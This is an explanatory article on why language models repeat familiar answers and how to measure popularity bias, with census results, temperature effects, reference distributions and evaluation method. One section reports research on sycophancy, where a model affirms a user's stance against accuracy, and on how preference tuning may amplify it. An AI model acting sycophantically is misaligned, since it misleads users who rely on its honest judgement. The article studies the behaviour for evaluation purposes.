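# Why language models give the same familiar examples, and how to measure popularity bias

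## What it means for a model to favour familiar answers

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, drawing each piece at random with probabilities it has learned from a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people ask them to name a tree or a painter, recommend a hotel, or suggest a paper to cite. Such requests often have hundreds of valid answers, but the models return a few of them over and over, and those few tend to be familiar. Researchers study this tendency under several names, including mode collapse, homogenisation and popularity bias, which do not all mean the same thing.

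*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) reports a deliberately simple test of 105 models from more than twenty developers, using 96 short requests. Nearly all the requests take the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", with categories that range from cheeses and tools to philosophers, car brands and virtues. The exception is "Pick a word", which allows any English word. The design called for sending each request to each model eight times, each time in a fresh conversation and without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer usually places before the user's first message). The models span five years of releases, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, and include small open models and models tuned to play characters. Parikh cut every reply down to one lower-case word, merged plurals and spelling variants, and counted exact matches, so no second model had to judge whether two answers were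 alike. This produced 78,348 usable answers.

*Oak* makes up 95% of answers to the tree question, *hammer* 95% of the tools, *rose* 92% of the flowers and *Sahara* 99% of the deserts. The most common answer in a set is its modal answer, and the fraction of answers that match it is the modal share. The modal share is at least 80% in 28 of the 96 categories, and the median across all categories is 58%. It is much lower in some categories, such as virtues, where *honesty* is the most common answer with 23%, and reptiles, where no answer exceeds 27%. The oddest result is that 372 of the 816 answers to "Pick a word" (46%) were *serendipity*. *Apple* came second with 44, and there were only 122 different words in total.

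This is not due to the small models in the panel. The average modal share is 64% among the 87 models from major labs and 56% among the other 18. The two groups have the same modal answer in 82 categories.

### How a model arrives at "oak"

Nothing in the model looks up a list of trees. The model takes in the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a fragment of one. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token from them. With $z_i$ for the score of token $i$ and $T$ for the temperature, the formula is

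$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Temperature is a setting that makes the draw more or less random. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives *oak* a probability of 60%, *maple* 30% and *willow* 10%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so *oak* rises to 78% and *willow* falls to 2%. Raising it to 2 takes square roots instead, which gives about 47%, 33% and 19%. At 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

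Uneven probabilities are therefore enough to explain repetition, and the share of many runs that give a particular answer estimates its probability. Changing the temperature can flatten or sharpen the distribution, but it never changes the order of the answers, so *oak* stays more likely than *maple* at every setting.

Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, found that language models gave more varied word associations at higher temperatures, but the responses were less typical of what people say. They tested three open models on 490 cue words, collecting responses a hundred times per word at each of four temperatures. The model developer Cohere gives advice consistent with this finding in its help page *Temperature*, recommending low settings for tasks with a correct answer and a higher one if the model starts to repeat itself.

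Users cannot always control a model's temperature. Parikh requested a temperature of 1, then re-ran all the questions at 0, which should make a model's answers less varied. The answers became less varied on only 58 of 105 routes, where a route is a model hosted by a particular company. No Claude model changed, nor did any GPT model from GPT-5 on. OpenRouter, which relayed the requests, states that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and that text shifts the probabilities of the answer word. Parikh could switch the reasoning off in 25 models, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with it on.

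### Where the probabilities come from

Developers train an assistant in stages, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The first and longest stage produces a base model, which learns only to predict the next token of ordinary text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a main pass over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Text on that scale surely mentions oaks far more often than hornbeams. An item's pretraining exposure is how often it appears in that text. A base model does not yet respond as an assistant would, and may well continue "Name a tree." with "Name a flower.", because lists of questions are a common kind of text.

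In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on example requests with good answers, and the model learns to reply. Other models can write these answers, so one model's habits can pass to another. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million examples that two other models had generated.

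Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better, to make a model more likely to give answers like the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the answers, a reward model is trained to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, trains the assistant on the pairs without a separate reward model. A model can also judge the answers. Olmo 3's developers built their pairs from the outputs of other models and used a GPT model to judge some of them. Many developers add a last round of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers, for instance in mathematics and code.

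The Allen Institute published a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from the end of each training stage. Anyone can prompt each checkpoint with "Name a tree" and see at which stage the answers become less varied. This is impossible with a commercial model whose developer releases only the finished version.

### Concentration, popularity bias, typicality and homogenisation

A figure such as 95% for *oak* can mean several things. Concentration is the extent to which a few items dominate a set of answers, whatever those items are. Popularity bias is the tendency to return well-known items more often than a stated comparison would justify. Showing it requires a measure of fame, such as Wikipedia page views or pretraining exposure, and a reference distribution of answers to compare with the model's. Typicality is how good an example of its category an item is, so it is a property of the item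 itself. Homogenisation is the process by which the outputs of different models, or the work of people who use them, become more alike, so it is not a property of one model alone.

The invented cases below all use the request "Name a bird", and each has one of the four properties without the others. People treat robins and sparrows as more typical birds than toucans and penguins, a long-standing finding that *Approximating Cognitive Representations Using Space* (2026) restates. The reference distribution is an even spread over all bird species, and in the first three cases other models give quite different answers.

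| Answers over many runs | Property | Why the others are missing |
|---|---|---|
| *Hoatzin*, every time | Concentration | Few people know this South American bird, whose chicks have claws on their wings, and it is a poor example of a bird |
| *Penguin*, *ostrich*, *flamingo*, *peacock* and many other famous oddities, equally often | Popularity bias | No answer dominates, and none is a typical bird |
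| Dozens of little-known small songbirds, equally often | Typicality | No answer dominates, and none is famous |
| Two models, each spread evenly over the same long list of obscure, odd birds | Homogenisation | Neither model repeats itself much or favours famous or typical birds |

A model can give the same answer repeatedly without choosing the most common one. Claude Fable 5 returned *gouda* for a cheese and *mango* for a fruit in eight runs out of eight, while *apple* dominated the panel's fruit answers. Popularity bias can appear in a single answer. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was Marie de' Medici. DeepSeek-V2-Lite picked Marguerite of Valois, a wrong option with a much higher Wikipedia page-view score (1.00 against 0.356). For the cue word *beach*, Rodriguez and colleagues got *sand* from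 47% of people, 49% of one model's runs and 100% of another's. *Sand* is an equally typical response in all three cases, but the first model gave 17 different responses and the second gave only *sand*.

The properties are easy to confuse because they often occur together. In *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories*, Banks and Connell (2022) asked one group of people to name as many members of a category as they could in a minute and another group to rate how good an example each one was. People named the better examples more often, though the correlation was only moderate. According to *Bridging the “retrieval gap”* (2026), research on categories has generally found that typicality predicts which examples people produce better than word frequency does.

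*Oak* is common among the answers, famous, typical and shared by nearly every model, so it cannot help distinguish these four properties. A pooled modal share as high as its 95% is possible only if most models repeat themselves and agree with one another. A middling share, such as the 46% for *serendipity*, could arise if about half the models always returned the word or if all of them returned it about half the time. A high share does not establish popularity bias by itself. *Serendipity* is a rare word, ranking 113th of the 122 answers by frequency in English. *Oak* is well known, but calling its 95% share excessive requires a reasonable share to compare it with, and people often name it too (31% of the American undergraduates in an older study named it first).

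### The comparison with sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it as affirming a user's stated or implied stance even when that conflicts with accuracy or sound judgement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only where the context calls for correction or resistance, since agreeing with a true claim is a right answer.

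Both definitions require a stance for the model to agree with. "Name a tree" contains none, not even a faintly implied one like that in a question about why "so-called experts" lie about climate change. The census also used no system prompt or earlier conversation, so agreement with the user cannot explain its results. Agreement could explain why a model answers *oak* to "I think oaks are the finest trees there are. Name a tree." Questions meant to measure favouritism towards familiar items should therefore leave out such remarks.

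The two tendencies might still have a common source in training on human approval. People like agreement, and they may also like familiar text. Shapira and colleagues work out how such a liking passes into a model. In their idealised account, preference tuning multiplies the base model's probability for each answer $y$ by a factor that depends on the reward $r(y)$:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

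Here $\beta$ is the strength of the training pressure. If a base model agrees with a false claim in 30% of its answers, and the reward weights each agreeing answer twice as heavily as a correcting one, agreement rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or 46%. When $\beta$ is small, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on whether agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. If the base model never agrees with the claim, this reweighting cannot make it agree.

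The same arithmetic would make a model favour *oak* over *maple* if raters slightly preferred the more familiar word. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found such a preference in ratings of equally correct answers and named it typicality bias. It may explain why one-word answers narrow, but that remains to be tested, and the sycophancy half of the comparison is also disputed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human comparisons and found only a weak preference for agreement. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common outcome in all three. Weak preferences could still matter, because strong training pressure magnifies small differences in reward.

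Comparisons of training checkpoints suggest that sycophancy does not come from preference tuning alone. Yang and colleagues ran three tests of sycophancy on three open models. After supervised fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference tuning, which raised the score in only four of nine cases. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deferring to a claim in the prompt from dropping a correct answer because the user objects. Every base model tested already deferred to claims in the prompt, and more so when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Dropping correct answers was largely absent from base models but present in every later checkpoint tested. Studies that measure different mixtures of these behaviours will disagree about when sycophancy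 begins. All these models have roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the findings are only indirect evidence about the leading assistants.

If approval drives both tendencies, concentration and sycophancy should rise together at the stage where approval enters training, and rise less when the preference data don't favour familiar or agreeable text. A simple version of the hypothesis fits badly with Parikh's own checkpoints, where the largest shift towards the shared answers comes with supervised fine-tuning. Olmo 3 is also poorly suited to testing the role of human approval, because its preference pairs came from other models and any rise at that stage would reflect human taste only indirectly.

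## Choosing what to compare the model with

The same answers can look concentrated or varied, depending on what they are compared with. When Parikh asked the census models to name a country, they gave 820 answers, and no country made up more than 31% of them. An even spread over the world's roughly 195 countries would give each about 0.5%, so the top answer came up some sixty times more often than it would under an even spread. American students named the United States first 66% of the time, and the models' answers look unusually varied next to theirs. India, the most populous country, has roughly 18% of the world's people, and compared with that share the models' answers look mildly concentrated.

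The United States appears twice in the 820 answers, or 0.2%. Its share would be about twice as large if the answers were spread evenly across countries, 4% if they matched world population, and 66% if they matched the students' answers. Models can therefore be too concentrated overall and still name one of the world's best-known countries too rarely.

"Too concentrated" has no meaning until someone names a reference distribution, and the right one depends on the complaint.

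| Complaint | Reference distribution that tests it |
|---|---|
| Valid answers do not get an equal chance | An even spread over a list of valid answers |
| The model is less varied than people are | What people say when asked the same thing |
| Big names get more than their real weight | Shares of sales, population or citations |
| Training exaggerated a preference already in the text | Shares of mentions in the training text |
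| People see less variety than they would have found themselves | The results of a web search |
| The suggestion does not suit the person who asked | That user's own taste |

It is best to choose the comparison before looking at the answers, because an evaluator who looks first can nearly always find one among the six that gives the result they want.

### An even spread over valid answers

Some requests, unlike "Name a tree", imply how often each answer should appear. People who ask for a random number between 1 and 10 usually mean that each number should be equally likely, so the right comparison is an even spread. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, made this request to three small models. Two of them gave 5 more than 60% of the time, and none produced all ten numbers in 1,000 attempts.

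For most other requests, the comparison requires a list of valid answers. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) measures coverage, the fraction of such a list that a model's answers include. When asked for a text about a famous physicist, the models named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. Across the professions tested, ten models together covered between 2% and 24% of the corresponding lists. The *Verbalized Sampling* paper by Zhang and colleagues tested a range of models on 40 questions, each with at least 20 valid answers. A hundred ordinary requests per question produced only 10% of the valid answers on average. Almost every reply was correct, so a test of accuracy would not have detected the missing answers.

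Coverage figures depend on the number of runs. If a model drew perfectly evenly from a list of 1,000 names, a hundred runs would produce about 95 different names, which is less than 10% of the list. It is fairer to compare a model's coverage with what an even draw would cover in the same number of runs. Another result from Kirsten and colleagues is more informative because it allows this comparison. Ten runs of the same request produced between 1.9 and 4 different valid names on average, depending on the model, while an even draw from a long list would give nearly ten.

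The list can also make the comparison less reliable. Kirsten and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia's lists are incomplete and may have their own biases. The result can also depend on how finely the list divides things. For example, oaks have several hundred entries in a list of tree species but may have only one in a list of common names. Some questions have no list. There are at least 200 known proofs that there are infinitely many primes, and in ten attempts the models gave only Euclid's. To measure coverage, someone has to sort the proofs into strategies, and a different sorting would give a different score.

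Even with a perfect list of possible answers, equal chances may not be desirable. A request for a *famous* physicist rules out most of a long list, and few people who ask for a tree want a hornbeam as often as an oak. Kirsten and colleagues call coverage narrow only relative to a threshold, which they leave to the context. An even spread is therefore most useful as a fixed baseline for comparing how uneven two models' answers are, and it is a poor target unless the request calls for a random choice or equal treatment.

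### What people say

Psychologists have collected people's answers to this kind of question for decades. In 2004, Van Overschelde, Rawson and Dunlosky published category norms, which are tables of the examples people give for each category. They asked American undergraduates to list as many members of a category as they could. The tables record how many people put each item first, which gives a distribution to compare with a model's one-word answers.

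Twenty of the categories match ones in the census, and the models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of them. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first responses. The models also rarely give some answers that are common among people. *Orange* was the first fruit for 14% of the students but made up only 3 of 828 model answers. *Tomato* was the first vegetable for 11% of students but made up only 0.2% of model answers, although a tomato is botanically a fruit.

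These figures pool eight runs from each model, while each student contributes one answer. Parikh therefore repeated the comparison using only each model's most frequent answer, in the 14 categories where the full human distribution was available. Each group's top answer accounted for 75% of the models' answers and 34% of the students'. The effective number of answers, which is how many equally common answers would give the same diversity, was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. At least one student had also given the model's answer in 92% of cases, but the two groups had the same top answer in only 5 of the 14 categories.

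The two exceptions among the 20 categories are occupations, where *doctor* took 33% of the students' answers and 32% of the models', and countries, where the top answer took 66% of the students' answers and 31% of the models'. Countries are an exception because the students named the one they lived in, while the models, which have no home country, named places such as Japan, France and Canada. The students' 66% also depends on all of them coming from one place. In a worldwide sample with the same habit, answers would be spread over many home countries, and the models' answers might well look more concentrated again.

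Researchers who compare a model with people therefore need to specify which people. The same problem appears in older norms for sports, where participants in London most often named soccer, rugby and tennis, while Americans most often named American football, baseball and basketball. Undergraduates from about 2004 are a narrow group, and Parikh expects answers from a broader population to be more spread out. For American English, *Category norms with a cross-sectional sample of adults in the United States* provides answers in 70 categories from a more mixed group of 246 young, middle-aged and older adults.

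The students also knew they were writing a list, whereas each model had to give a single word. The 20 shared categories lean towards ones with an obvious best example, since the models' average of 69% on them is well above the census median of 58%. Wording matters too. *Diamond* made up 30% of the models' answers to "Name a gemstone" but 88% when the request used the norms' phrase, "a precious stone". Parikh therefore re-ran the six categories whose wording differed, using the norms' phrases on 44 models.

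None of these problems seems large enough to explain the gap between 36% and 69%. People who are about to write a list probably start with the obvious items, which would make the students' answers look more concentrated than if each had given only one word. The direction of the result is fairly reliable, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

Human answers are the natural comparison for a claim that models sound less varied than people, but they are less convincing as a goal for models. People also repeat what comes easily to mind, and a model that copied the students would name the United States two-thirds of the time to users everywhere.

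### Shares in the world

For recommendations, the obvious comparison is often with figures that don't come from text, such as a hotel's share of a city's rooms or a paper's share of citations in its field. These help show who gains or loses from what the model recommends, and they are often public. But the evaluator has to choose the quantity, place and year, and those choices can determine whether the model looks biased.

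Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues asked three models for an English first name "chosen completely at random". They could have compared the results with an even spread over all names or with the names that parents actually choose. They chose American births in 2022 as a reasonable baseline. A sample of 1,000 births contained 714 different names, while 1,000 runs of each model gave between 129 and 225. One model, Gemma, gave the name *Anya* about 40% of the time, and no baby in the sample had that name.

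By this comparison, Gemma's answers are extremely concentrated but do not show popularity bias, because the name it gives most often, *Anya*, is rare. *Anya* might have looked popular if the researchers had measured fame by appearances in fantasy fiction.

World shares also have a drawback as a standard of fairness, because they already result from fame, advertising and luck. A model that recommends papers exactly in proportion to their citations would pass, even though a paper with ten times the citations of another would get ten times the recommendations, some of which would lead to more citations. Passing shows that the model's answers do not exaggerate the existing inequality, but it does not show that the inequality is acceptable.

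### Shares in the training text

Another possibility is to ask whether a model names things about as often as its training text does. Zhang and colleagues tried this with "Name a US state". They searched RedPajama, an open collection of roughly 900 million web documents, for the name of each state and turned the counts into shares. They then measured how far the models' answers were from those shares, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $r_i$ for the reference share of answer $i$ and $m_i$ for the model's share, its usual form is

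$$D(r \,\|\, m) = \sum_i r_i \ln \frac{r_i}{m_i}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. If the reference is split 50–50 between two answers and the model's answers are split 90–10, the divergence is 0.51.

The researchers asked for the states in several ways. In one, they requested a list of all the answers, and in another, they also requested a probability for each answer. The results for both differed greatly depending on the reference.

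| Model and request | Divergence from the training text | Divergence from an even spread |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, list | 0.438 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4.1, list with probabilities | 0.132 | 0.352 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, list | 0.438 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, list with probabilities | 0.122 | 0.412 |

The plain lists match an even spread perfectly and the training text rather poorly. The lists with probabilities match the training text better and an even spread worse, so which request looks better depends on the reference. The plain lists also differ from the states' shares of population. They give each state 2%, but at the 2020 census California had about 12% of the population of the fifty states and Wyoming less than 0.2%.

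The perfect zeros are weak evidence about the model's preferences. A complete list names every state once, so its spread is even whatever the model prefers. The probabilities are numbers the model wrote down, and they may not match how often it would give each state if asked for one. When the researchers asked for one state at a time, the models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. The divergences from the training text were then 14.9 and 16.2, but their size is not meaningful. The formula gives infinity whenever the model never names a state that the reference includes, so figures this large probably reflect whatever small number the software used in place of zero.

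RedPajama is only a stand-in for the training data of GPT-4.1 and Claude. Their developers have not published that data, and it may differ from RedPajama. Counting state names also picks up other uses of the same words, since "Washington" is also a city and a president, and "Georgia" is also a country.

The census includes a rougher version of the same comparison, using general word frequencies in English. A program that picked among the models' answers in proportion to how common each word is would give the models' modal answer 12% of the time on average, whereas the models gave it 63% of the time. *Potato* is a more common word than *carrot*, yet it accounts for only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. Frequency in text alone cannot explain this concentration, so something else must be exaggerating the differences in frequency or selecting among the answers.

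Comparing a model's answers with its training text is best suited to questions about causes. If the two match, any favouritism was probably there before the developer trained the model to act as an assistant. The favouritism can still be harmful, because web pages are also mostly about a few well-known things.

### The results of a web search

A search engine is a practical comparison because many people now ask a model what they would once have looked up. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared 27 models with Google on 155 topics, including historical events and public figures from 12 countries. They sent each model 200 differently worded requests per topic, such as a request for an essay. One program split the replies into single claims, and another grouped claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated the effective number of different claims.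 They put up to 40 of Google's top pages on each topic through the same steps.

Every model fell short of the search results, which contained an effective 3,110 claims per topic on average. That is 18.7% more than the 2,621 from GPT-5, the best model tested. The true gap is probably larger. The researchers trimmed the samples to make them about equally complete, but the search samples were often less complete to begin with. The researchers also searched only for the topic's name, but gave the models 200 different requests.

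Newer releases were more diverse in most model families, with the largest gains in GPT-5 and Gemma 3. In the census, however, GPT-5's one-word answers were closer to those of other models than GPT-3.5's were. These findings are compatible because a model can include more facts in its essays about the Berlin Wall and still name the same tree as every other model.

Search results are not a neutral standard, however. Search engines rank pages partly by how many others link to them, so they have a popularity bias of their own. Results also depend on location, and Wright and colleagues searched from the United States. When they gave the models search results to read before answering, diversity rose more for topics from some countries than others, with larger gains where the search results were more varied. The measure counts false claims as well as true ones, and few people read forty pages on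 a topic. The comparison does show that, at least on these topics, a public relying on models would see a narrower range of claims than one reading the top pages.

### The user's taste, and when the popular answer is right

A person who asks for a book usually wants one they will enjoy and doesn't care how often the model recommends it to others. Kirsten and colleagues note that details such as language, genre and what the reader already knows can justify a narrower range of answers. A model that recommends the same three novels to everyone who likes Swedish crime fiction may serve them well. To test whether it does, an evaluator needs to know what each user likes, from their past choices or their ratings of the suggestions.

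Checking only whether each recommendation suits the user's taste can miss an effect that appears only across many users. For example, a city might have forty equally good quiet hotels and a thousand visitors who all like quiet hotels. If a model sends them all to the same hotel, each visitor gets a suitable recommendation, but the other thirty-nine hotels get no guests.

The same tension arises without any personal details. Suppose that half of all users would be happiest with answer A, 30% with B and 20% with C, and the model cannot tell them apart. Always answering A satisfies 50% of them. Answering in proportion to their tastes satisfies only 38% (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), because the model often gives B to someone who wanted A. Always answering A is therefore the best policy for each single request, even though it concentrates every response on one answer. Since a high modal share can result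 from giving each user the answer most likely to satisfy them, objections to it have to rest on its effects across users or on users who want to explore.

For some requests, the popular answer is the better one. A child learning what a bird is will learn more from a robin than from a penguin, mainly because the robin is more typical, though its being well known also helps. A speaker who needs a painter the whole audience will recognise has to choose a famous one. Penalising the model for repeating itself would be a mistake in either case. But the same learner may later want something different. Kirsten and colleagues give the example of a student who would benefit from seeing several proofs of one theorem.

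Fame can also be a sign of quality. If thousands of teachers have kept using a textbook for twenty years, that is some evidence that it is good, and it is a reasonable suggestion when a model has no other information. The argument is much weaker where things become famous mainly because they are already visible, like a restaurant at the top of every list. An evaluator who wants to justify a model's bias towards famous examples on these grounds should check the link between fame and quality with a measure of quality that does not itself depend on fame, such as blind ratings or questions with a known answer. The question about Marie de' Medici had a known answer, and the more famous name was wrong.

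## Writing the questions and collecting the answers

After choosing a reference distribution, an evaluator needs answers that can be fairly compared with it. The steps, in order, are to define the category, write several wordings of the question, fix the settings, repeat each question, clean the replies, and merge different names for the same item. A choice at any step can change a result by tens of percentage points, so it is best to write the choices down before collecting any answers.

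### Defining the category and wording the question

The category definition determines which answers count as valid, including borderline ones such as bamboo for a tree. It also has to match the definition used in the reference data. The category in the human norms was "a four-footed animal", while in the census it was "an animal", which includes eagles.

Wording can matter even when the valid answers hardly change. Asking for "a precious stone" raised *diamond* from 30% of the gemstone answers to 88%. Jewellers traditionally reserve that phrase for diamonds, sapphires, rubies and emeralds, but those four already made up 92% of the gemstone answers, with *sapphire* at 27%, *ruby* at 21% and *emerald* at 14%. The phrase therefore mostly changed which of the four the models chose. The 88% comes from a smaller panel of 44 models, but that cannot explain much of the gap, because *sapphire* led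 the gemstone answers in July among the 41 of those models that Parikh could test again later.

An evaluator who used only one wording would have reported gemstones as either one of the most varied categories or one of the most concentrated, depending on the wording. Using three to five wordings per category gives some protection against this. Calculating the modal share for each wording and then averaging is better than pooling the answers first. If a model always says *diamond* to one wording and *sapphire* to another, the pooled modal share is 50%, although the model never varied its answer to either wording.

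A model that drafts the wordings for an evaluation can show the same narrowing the evaluation is meant to measure. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle email, reports that a model asked for one rewrite of a test request at a time kept reusing the same stock opening. The researchers instead asked for six rewrites at once, each with a different framing, and favoured the openings they had used least.

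### The form of the answer

A one-word limit makes answers easy to count, but it could also cause the concentration. To check this, Parikh asked the whole panel again without the limit and counted the first item each reply gave as its answer. *Oak* went from 94% to 95%, *apple* from 83% to 84%, *blue* from 81% to 77% and *rose* from 93% to 85%, so the limit doesn't explain why these answers dominate.

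People's names are an exception. Picasso is the most common painter, at 59%, when models may use only one word, but Vincent van Gogh is the most common when they can reply freely. This is probably because Picasso is usually known by one word and Van Gogh by at least two. Questions about people, places or companies should therefore allow a full name. The one-word limit also affects comparisons between models. Ranking models by how unusual their answers were gave only moderately similar results with and without the limit (a correlation of 0.58, where 1 means the same ranking).

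Software often asks for answers in JSON, a format for labelled data that other programs can read. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, replaced the one-word instruction with a request for JSON and changed nothing else. *Serendipity* rose from 41% to 64% of the answers to "Pick a word", and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of 31 categories. It changed for insects (*ant* to *butterfly*), board games (*chess* to *Monopoly*) and dances (*salsa* to *tango*), where the original answer was only weakly favoured.

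XML, another format common in software, narrowed the answers about as much as JSON did. YAML and CSV had no reliable effect across the full set of questions, and putting answers in square brackets made them slightly more varied. The format can completely change an individual model's answers. Claude Fable 5 never gave *cerulean* as a colour in 20 ordinary runs but gave it every time in JSON. A travel company whose software asks a model for hotels in JSON should test the model in JSON, because a test in ordinary chat may give quite different results.

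Requiring a specific answer format introduces its own errors. Some replies copied the placeholder from the instructions, such as "answer", and Parikh discarded these. Two older models produced valid CSV only about 1% of the time. Counting their malformed replies as answers made one of them, Granite, look far more original than it was.

### One answer, a list or a conversation

An evaluator can ask for one tree in each of ten separate conversations, for a list of ten trees, or for another tree ten times in the same conversation. The results are not interchangeable, because *oak* can make up 100% of the answers in separate conversations but at most 10% of the items in lists of ten without repeats, even if it comes first in every list.

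Repeating a question in one conversation is not a substitute for asking it in separate conversations, because the model can see its earlier answers. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked eight models the same multiple-choice questions 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in a row in one conversation. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, chose 7 as a random digit about 70% of the time in separate conversations, but chose each digit roughly 10% of the time when it could see its earlier answers. Its most common answer fell from 77% to 29% of answers on questions that asked for a random choice, but only from 89% to 68% on questions that asked for a preference.

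Asking for a list also tends to produce more variety than repeatedly asking for a single answer. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked open models for one answer, two answers or as many as possible, and the last request produced the most varied set. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues (2025) compared separate solutions, lists of solutions and successive solutions to school maths problems, using small Qwen3 models. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of distinct word sequences was 45% for separate solutions, 73% for lists and 63% for successive solutions. The figure for lists overstates their variety, because they averaged only 2.8 usable solutions against 4.2 for separate requests, and a smaller set has less room for repetition. Successive solutions averaged 4.9, so they didn't have this advantage.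 The more varied methods were sometimes less accurate. The 14-billion-parameter model got 94% of its separate solutions right but only 73% of its successive ones.

An evaluator can use separate conversations to study people who ask once and take the answer, or lists to study people who ask for options. With lists, the evaluator can repeat the same request many times and count how many lists include each item. The evaluator should also record the first item on each list, because it matches the first responses in the human norms more closely than a one-word answer does.

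### Fixing the settings

In the census re-run at temperature 0, Parikh counted 47 of the 105 services as ignoring the request, because their number of different answers per run fell by less than 0.05. This test is less informative for very repetitive models. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged only about 1.2 different answers in eight runs at the original setting, so its number could hardly fall. A report that lists the temperature as 0 may therefore describe a setting that never took effect. A simple check is to ask a question with varied answers, such as "Name a reptile", twenty times at 0 and twenty times at 1. If the answers vary as much at 0, the report should give the temperature as requested but unconfirmed.

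Where the temperature setting works, changing it can reverse a conclusion about a model. The census scores each model by its surprisal, measured in bits, which is higher when other models rarely give the same answers. WizardLM-2 had the fifth-highest surprisal of the 105 models at temperature 1 and the lowest at temperature 0.

Reasoning also lowered surprisal. For the 25 models where it can be switched off, the average was 1.54 bits with reasoning and 2.10 without. Each bit is a factor of two, so other models were about 1.5 times as likely to give the answers produced with reasoning. An evaluator who leaves reasoning on for one model and off for another could mistake this effect for a difference between the models. The setting users normally get is usually the right one to test, and a small extra run with the other setting shows how much reasoning changes the results.

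The same model name can also cover different products. Several companies may host an open model, and a relay such as OpenRouter chooses among them unless the evaluator names one. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, sent the census questions to 96 hosted services for 13 open models and compared the answers with the known answer patterns of 94 models. The answers matched the advertised model for 92 of the services. One service sold as Llama 4 Maverick appeared to be running Gemma 4, a model from another company. Two of three replies identified the model as Gemma, and the service charged for exactly the number of tokens that Gemma would use. The host said it was running the official Llama release but did not explain the token counts. When Parikh sent ten requests for Llama 4 Maverick that day without naming a host, four went to that service.

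Hosts can also run the right model with different settings. Of 15 hosts serving DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 used reasoning on nearly every request, three never did, and one did on 38% of requests. Evaluators should therefore use one host for each model and record which one.

Even a bland system prompt changes the answers. Parikh tried to identify each of 14 models from its answers to 31 questions, each asked twice. The method succeeded 98% of the time with no system prompt, 89% with "You are a helpful assistant." and 86% with a short made-up persona. Leaving the system prompt empty does not guarantee that the model sees only the question. The same one-line question was billed as 1,247 input tokens on Grok 4.7 and 12 on GPT-4o, so some hidden text must have come before it on Grok. An evaluator can therefore state only that they sent no system prompt of their own.

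### How many times to ask

Model answers vary from run to run, so one reply is weak evidence of how a model usually answers. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) proposes a way to choose the number of runs when auditing brand recommendations. The method separates variation from the randomness of each reply, the phrasing of the question, the model, and changes in the model over time. These sources can interact; for example, changing the language may affect one model more than another. Extra runs average out only the randomness of the replies, so a thousand runs of "Name a gemstone" would not have revealed the effect of asking for "a precious stone" instead.

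The method measures how reliably a given number of runs can tell questions apart:

$$G = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}$$

Here $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance of the true averages across questions, $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance between runs of the same question, and $n$ is the number of runs. $G$ is close to 1 when the differences between the observed averages are mostly real, and close to 0 when they are mostly due to chance. A common target is 0.80, which requires $n = 4\sigma_e^2/\sigma_c^2$. Żatuchin recommends estimating the two variances from a pilot of about ten runs, then using them to calculate $n$.

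Two of Żatuchin's datasets show why different audits need different numbers of runs. Both record the number of brands named in each answer on a logarithmic scale.

| Data | Variance between questions | Variance between runs | Reliability at five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 different questions, three models | 0.414 | 0.080 | 0.96 |
| Five versions of one gift question, Gemini only | 0.006 | 0.082 | 0.27 |

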